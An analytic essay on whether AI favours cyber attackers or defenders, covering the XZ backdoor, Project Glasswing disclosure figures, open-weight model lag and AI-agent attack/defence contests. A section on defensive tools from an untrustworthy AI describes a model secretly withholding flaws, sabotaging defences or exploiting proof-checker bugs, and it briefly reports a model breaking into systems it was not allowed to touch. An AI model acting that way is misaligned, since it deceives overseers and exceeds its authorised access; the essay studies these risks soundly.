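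Two releases of XZ in early 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way in, that would have let its owner run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to XZ. He found the backdoor about five weeks after the first of the two releases, before most Linux systems had installed either.

Part of the attack was in the packages that Jia Tan released but not in the public source code. Reproducible builds are meant to expose this kind of difference. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Several independent parties can then build a program and compare the results, so they will notice if an attacker tampers with one build machine.

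Reproducible builds would not have been enough to catch the XZ backdoor, because anyone who rebuilt the program from the tampered package would have got the same backdoor. Somebody would have had to recreate the package from the public source and compare the two. If Jia Tan had put everything in the public source, the two would have matched, so a second person also has to review each change.

The XZ attack took more than two years of work under a false identity. AI could make such work easy enough to try on hundreds of projects at once, and the persuasion experiments suggest it could write effective messages to tired maintainers. But defenders could also use AI to compare every release with its source, which few volunteers have time to do.

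Verizon's 2026 report describes a 2025 campaign that required no tampering with code. Customers of Salesforce, which stores companies' sales records, had connected it to a chat tool called Salesloft Drift by giving Drift access tokens, which work like passwords for programs. Attackers obtained the tokens from Drift and used them to take the customers' data from Salesforce.

Reproducible builds don't protect against stolen tokens. A customer could have reduced the damage by giving Drift access to fewer records and replacing its tokens often. Verizon traces many of the year's cloud breaches involving suppliers to similar basic failures, including missing login checks and excessive permissions.

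### Insiders and physical access

An employee who misuses legitimate access doesn't have to break in. Insider misuse made up only 3 percent of the breaches in the 2026 report. The motive was convenience in 60 percent of those cases, such as an employee emailing files to a personal account to work from home, and money in a third. But Verizon warns that a malicious employee with high privileges can do as much harm as an outside attacker, or more.

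AI might make it easier to recruit or blackmail insiders by searching large amounts of personal data for something to use against them. One of Verizon's contributors found that about 1 in 500 employees had opened extremist, exploitative or similarly compromising material on a work computer. Verizon links this material to a greater risk of coercion but gives no figure for how often attackers have used it.

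AI helps attackers least with physical access. Someone still has to enter the clinic to steal its server or plug in a device, and that person can be seen and arrested. AI could help plan the visit or persuade someone to make it.

Separation of duties, which means that no one can complete a dangerous action alone, is a defence against both. For example, the clinic could require two people to approve any export of all patient records. If 1 in 500 employees would give in to blackmail, and the two approvers are independent, only 1 pair in 250,000 would both give in. The second approval adds much less protection if the second approver approves everything without reading it, or if one false story can fool both approvers.

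Requiring a second person's approval protects against both deception and tampering. Attackers gain less by deceiving a help-desk worker who can't replace a doctor's passkey without that approval, and a second reviewer would have made Jia Tan's tampering harder.

### Whether flawless code would still matter

One objection to removing software flaws is that attackers would use these routes instead. They already begin more breaches with stolen passwords and deception than with exploits. They can also buy access to organisations' networks from other criminals. Verizon examined such offers and found typical prices of about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. Flawless code would therefore prevent fewer breaches than the 31 percent that now begin with an exploited flaw.

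Routes that need no software flaw vary in speed, though the usual reply is that they are slower, easier to detect and harder to use on a large scale than those that do. The XZ attack was slower, and most attempts to recruit an insider probably are too. Buying a working password is not, and AI has made personalised phishing faster.

The claim about detection is the weakest. An attacker who logs in with a real password looks much like an employee. Verizon has also seen attackers replace well-known hacking tools with the remote-access software that staff use. AI-driven exploits can be easier to spot, as Google found with systems that generated a lot of visible traffic.

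There is better evidence that software flaws let attackers reach more targets at once. PHP2Shell exposed servers all over the world to the same attack within hours, whereas a stolen password usually gives access to one organisation. Phishing messages are easy to send in bulk, but each success typically yields one person's access. Supplier compromise is the main exception, since the attackers who took Drift's tokens reached many companies through one supplier.

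Verizon noted when it announced the report that its data predate the latest AI models, so they can't show how long this will last. Those models could increase the use of deception, but they could equally increase the use of exploits, whose share has grown much faster so far.

Flawless code also limits what an attacker can do after getting in. In a flawed system, someone with a receptionist's password may be able to exploit a flaw to gain an administrator's powers. If the code has no flaws and the permissions are right, that password gives access only to what the receptionist is allowed to see. To get further, the attacker has to deceive or bribe someone else, who may report the attempt.

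## Who gains when both sides have AI

Both attackers and defenders can use AI for nearly every task described so far, from finding flaws to deceiving a help desk. Whether important software becomes nearly flawless in time therefore depends partly on which side has the better model and for how long.

### Buterin's case for defence

In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin published an essay replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario, superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and, in one ending, wipes out humanity by 2030. Buterin objected that it gives the leading AI enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly as they are. He asked what would happen if both sides gained such powers.

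For cybersecurity, he expects an "endgame" that strongly favours defence. He points to the long decline in bugs per thousand lines of code and to the spread of sandboxes in consumer products. He argues that if good tools for finding bugs and verifying code are openly available, developers will run them on every change and find all the bugs before release.

The falling trend is weak evidence because Buterin took it from a survey that an AI model compiled for him, and because it assumes top-quality security techniques. The argument about developers can hold without the trend, but only if developers have tools about as good as the attackers' and use them first.

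Buterin expects some bugs to survive even then. Some will exist because human intentions are hard to state precisely. Others will remain in programs where security isn't critical, because companies will use cheaper engineering to add features instead of removing every flaw. He thinks neither exception applies to systems that keep people alive. The clinic's program is less clear-cut, since its supplier may well prefer adding a new booking page to making the old one more secure.

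Buterin's argument also requires defenders to have a superintelligent bug finder. If only the attacker has one, the attacker will find many bugs. He wrote that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". He therefore distrusts plans for one well-meaning company to win the race to powerful AI, and he thinks opposition to open models has its own risks. He also supports slowing the development of superintelligence, which would give defenders more time.

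### How large a lead is too large

Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the effect of a lead depends on how AI progress speeds up. If the power of AI doubles every six months, a developer six months ahead is always twice as powerful as its rival. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same lead makes it 64 times as powerful. In the worst case, the leader makes one sudden discovery and uses it to find all the other discoveries before anyone catches up.

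Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that a six-month lead is "probably too big", because he expects progress to become very fast. He was discussing how an AI might seize power by force, for example with biological weapons, but his reasons also apply to hacking. The stronger AI might think of an attack that the weaker one had not considered, or sabotage the weaker one's defences.

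Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several US companies were within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would also need an AI that people could trust, and he expects making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

Tom Davidson, another participant, thought a six-month lead seemed fine because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. This argument applies better to biological weapons than to hacking. Attackers, who didn't need to build any infrastructure first, made hundreds of thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell within two hours of the announcement.

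Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether anyone would build the defences in time. He asked where the AI is that talks people out of psychosis caused by other AI, if defensive AI naturally keeps pace with harmful AI. His example concerns a different danger, but it is a reason to doubt that defences will exist just because defenders could build them.

### Defensive tools from an untrustworthy AI

Several of Kokotajlo's commenters raised the separate problem that if the most capable AI systems are working against people, the same systems will be building the defences. The commenter abramdemski argued that the systems could fail to produce any defence that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version of it.

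Suppose the clinic's supplier asks a model to check its program, and the model finds 100 flaws but reports only 99. The supplier can't easily tell a flaw the model withheld from one it missed. A second model might find the missing flaw, but that would be weak evidence that the first had withheld it, because honest models also find different flaws, as they did in Unit 42's trial.

Davidson suggested asking human experts and the AI separately for their 50 most promising defensive projects. If the AI missed a great idea, its developers would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the model against it. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would ever agree on what counted as suspicious. An AI could run many impressive defensive projects and leave out only the ones that would stop it.

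Formal proofs help here because nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. Thane Ruthenis objected that a superintelligence could exploit bugs in the checker, or write something that people would predictably misunderstand. The error in Lean that let Trail of Bits "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem makes the worry about checker bugs more plausible, though Lean's small kernel was not at fault. Checking a proof with several independent kernels would make such bugs much harder to exploit, but it wouldn't help a reader who had misunderstood the statement being proved.

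These objections concern AI systems much more capable than today's. In the July attack on Hugging Face, a current model broke into systems it was not supposed to touch, which is different from secretly withholding flaws from its users.

### The attacker's model and the last check

Even with trustworthy tools, a check protects a program only against flaws that the AI model doing the check could find. The remaining risk depends on how far the attacker's model is ahead of the model that last checked the code.

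The formula for flaws spread evenly across levels of difficulty gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose that, every four months, progress in AI doubles the amount of searching a model does in an hour. A model that is one month newer then searches about 1.2 times as fast, and one that is twelve months newer searches eight times as fast. The table shows how many flaws the attacker can expect to find, with c at 10 as before.

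| Attacker's model is newer by | Attacker searches as long as the defender | Attacker searches a hundredth as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6.9 | 0.10 |
| 1 month | 7.8 | 0.12 |
| 6 months | 13.4 | 0.28 |
| 12 months | 22.0 | 0.77 |

In this model, a one-month gap makes little difference, but a twelve-month gap roughly triples the number of flaws found by an attacker who searches as long as the defender. The twelve-month gap also gives the weaker attacker a better than even chance of finding at least one flaw.

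Real progress is less smooth. A new model may find a type of flaw that the previous one could not find with any budget, and then the defender's earlier searches give no protection against flaws of that type. Such a jump is more likely during a twelve-month gap but can also happen during a one-month gap.

Two comparisons suggest that AI hacking ability sometimes improves in jumps. GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardened range, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to solve. Help Net Security reports that the successful models drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography, and that AISI had seen no comparable work on earlier ranges.

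Firefox is the other case. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues' *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks, and that Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Mythos Preview found 271 about two months later, though Mozilla's larger effort explains part of the difference.

Owners control part of this gap, because it depends on when they last checked their code. Suppose an attacker's model is six months behind the best one. If the clinic's supplier checks its program every January with the best model available, by November the attacker has a model as good as the best one in May, which is four months ahead of the model used in the last check. If the supplier checks every month instead, its last check always used a model at least five months ahead of the attacker's. An attacker with the best model would be up to a month ahead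 of the monthly supplier and up to twelve months ahead of the yearly one.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect software until someone fixes it, so defenders have to use any head start to repair flaws as well as to search for them.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to create such a head start with Project Glasswing, which gave defenders access to Mythos Preview before the public. In April 2026 Anthropic admitted launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. It later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

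In May, Anthropic reported that its researchers and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Anthropic didn't report how many of the ten thousand flaws the partners had fixed.

The record for open-source software is more detailed. The table's May figures come from Anthropic's May update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, in which Coopersmith (2026) copied figures to a security mailing list. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026) and include findings from other Claude models.

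| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, maintainers patched about 100 of the reported flaws a month, while Anthropic sent them about 650 new reports a month. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 flaws that remained in November, even if no more arrived.

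Checking the findings is slow too. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of the confirmed ones to maintainers. It sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without outside review.

VulnCheck, a security company that tracks exploited flaws, gives a harsher account. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Anthropic withholds a flaw's details from the ledger until its disclosure period ends, which may partly explain why the count is lower than 629. VulnCheck also found over 1,650 duplicates, up from two in September. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the duplicates may have built up more gradually than these counts suggest.

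The duplicates show that people outside Anthropic's programme could find the same flaws, and some of those people may be attackers. The developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, have seen researchers independently find bugs that AI tools had already found. The developers now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

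The unpatched flaws may also be less dangerous than Claude's ratings suggest. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The low count doesn't show that, because it could also mean that Glasswing achieved its purpose of getting flaws fixed before attackers used them.

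In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) disputed that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. After a Mythos scan of FFmpeg, depthfirst found flaws in it with public models, which partly supports him. But Mythos Preview did far better than public models on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing. If both results are typical, restricting access to Mythos did little to stop others from finding flaws, but it may have delayed working exploits for the difficult ones.

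### How long the head start lasts

Restricting access to a model helps only until attackers can get a similar one. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are the easiest to get. Their developers can't withdraw them, and users can remove many of the safeguards.

In July 2026, AISI compared two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that the two were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

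The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not the best model even then, so it was more than seven months behind on that test. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few of them.

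AISI also cautioned that open models might take longer to match the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Later test results are mixed. Kimi K3, an open model from July, finished The Last Ones only a few months after Mythos Preview first did. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) says the model scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, while leading US models averaged 76.2 percent. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits.

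In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a November analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry put the best open model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind. Barry used a different measure from AISI, so the estimate doesn't show that the gap has grown since July.

OpenAI, too, offers its most capable cybersecurity model, Daybreak, only to trusted partners. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an article in Russian, reports on two tests by the company Vals in which models attacked simulated company networks. Daybreak completed 81 percent of the tasks on average, and an open DeepSeek model completed 73 percent. The models were following multi-step instructions, so the tests are weaker evidence of whether they could plan such an attack alone.

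### Whether that is long enough

For a well-run product with automatic updates, four months is probably enough. Anthropic reported in May that a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Verizon found that organisations take a median of 43 days to install a fix, which brings the total to about two months, though the slowest cases take longer.

Open-source projects have not kept up with the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to their maintainers by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known by 2 November were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39 percent of them in more than five months. The true share is probably lower, because some patches must have been for later reports.

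That calculation is too pessimistic in other ways. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and they may decide that a report needs no fix, as curl's maintainers often did. The delay would still matter unless very few dangerous flaws were left. If a lag of 4 to 7 months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open model of similar skill would have appeared between August and November.

Defenders may therefore meet Buterin's condition and still lose some of these races. The leading AI companies are close enough in capability, and open models are not far behind, but a project with one maintainer can take longer to fix its code than the next model takes to come out.

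### A contest between AI agents

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, compared attack and defence directly by running 23 matches between two teams of AI agents on a commercial hacking-practice platform. The teams had identical vulnerable machines and 15 minutes per match. On each team, one agent attacked the opponent's machine while another defended the team's own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

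Across the 46 teams, 54.3 percent of the defending agents patched at least one flaw, while 28.3 percent of the attacking agents gained a foothold. But only 23.9 percent of defenders patched a flaw and kept their service fully available, and only 15.2 percent also kept attackers out. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent.

Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers, but it is weak evidence for either side. Defenders started with full control of their machine, while attackers had only an address. Patching one flaw is also much easier than keeping attackers out, since the machine may have other flaws.

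With 46 teams, the attackers' true success rate could plausibly be from 17 to 43 percent, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that attack and defence are equally effective. Twelve of the matches were draws, most often because neither team captured anything, and only three of the 11 decisive wins came from a successful attack. The strictest measure of defence counts a defence as successful even if the attack failed only because the attacker was incompetent.

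The researchers also didn't control how difficult the machines were, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the agents' software. The contest used a model from May 2025, long before Mythos Preview. A more useful contest would give both sides weeks, use current models, and vary how much newer the attackers' model is than the defenders'.

### What institutions expect

Good experiments are lacking, so the main assessments rely on reasoning about how attack and defence work. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in 2025 that there is no single answer to who gains, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals. AI may make computer systems larger and more complex, which gives defenders more to protect, but it may also leave them with fewer network connections to watch. It could replace some human weaknesses with weaknesses in the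 AI itself.

CSET thought defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if it reliably did the work that now overwhelms defenders, and if they kept up with newly discovered flaws. Defenders control the environment, so they can slow an intruder with extra checks and barriers. CSET called this advantage "far from guaranteed".

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by an international group of experts, also left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

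The National Academies expect attackers to gain first, but think defenders could gain an advantage later from AI that continuously checks, patches and monitors their own organisation's systems. Better AI would help defenders more because they can see those systems in full and attackers can't. Limits on who can use advanced models might give defenders more time, but the National Academies doubt that such limits can last.

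They also compare the present with the late 1990s, when companies rushed to connect computers to the internet. Buyers could see what a product did but could hardly measure how secure it was, so security came after major incidents. The same problem exists now, because there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's abilities in attack or defence.

Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, expect AI to favour "the defense eventually, probably", perhaps after a few years of constant hacking. They think the outcome depends on how easily people can confirm and patch a flaw. Both are often easy for phones, browsers and major internet services. In a large cloud system with thousands of interacting parts, it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is real. A flaw in a refrigerator or an electrical transformer may be easy to confirm but impossible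 to patch, so they would put such devices behind strict firewalls.

The forecasts by the National Academies and by Schneier and Raghavan follow Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which attackers gain first and defenders later. They are closer to CSET's position than they seem, because all of them make the defenders' advantage depend on whether organisations do the necessary work. None of them shows when the balance would change, and it could change years earlier for a browser than for a hospital's heating system.

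### Who lacks the means to defend

Microsoft employs engineers and has a system that delivers updates to its customers. By mid-November 2026, it had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes that year, including nearly 1,100 in November, according to Hackaday. In 2025 it averaged about 100 a month.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software have much less capacity to fix flaws than companies do. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At the time, it knew of 97 patches for the open-source flaws it had reported. Anthropic explained that companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depended on volunteers who had to coordinate with outsiders.

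Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Under its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic tries to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. This reduces the load on volunteers, but attackers won't slow down. Anthropic has since planned to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

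Small firms can afford to search for software flaws with AI. In the Vals tests, an attack with the DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3 in tokens, and one with GPT-6 Sol cost $17 to $46. The head of Vals thinks this gives defenders a strong reason to use open models. But the clinic's supplier would still have to pay a programmer to check the findings and fix the code.

The low cost of an attempt also makes small firms worth attacking. In Verizon's data, access to an ordinary account typically sells for $700. If an attempt costs $2.50, an attacker who resells access breaks even by succeeding once in 280 attempts. Real networks may be harder to enter than simulated ones, which would raise the cost of each attempt.

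Some faster remedies suit organisations that already have staff and money. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them. Those customers have to do their own testing, which a clinic without a technician can't do. The firewall maker SonicWall has told owners of an older generation of its products to replace them immediately, which means buying new equipment.

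Local governments often have similar limits. In November, when attackers began exploiting a flaw in some OpenSSH installations, US federal agencies had three days to patch it. A town whose only technician is on holiday would miss that deadline. Suppose the town also uses an AI model to check its water-billing program, whose supplier has since closed, and finds 30 flaws. The town can restrict access to the program or replace it, but it probably has neither the source code nor a programmer to fix the flaws.

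A hosted billing service might help the town more than a better scanner would. The company running the service could install each fix once to cover every town that uses it, though an attacker who broke into the company might reach all of them.
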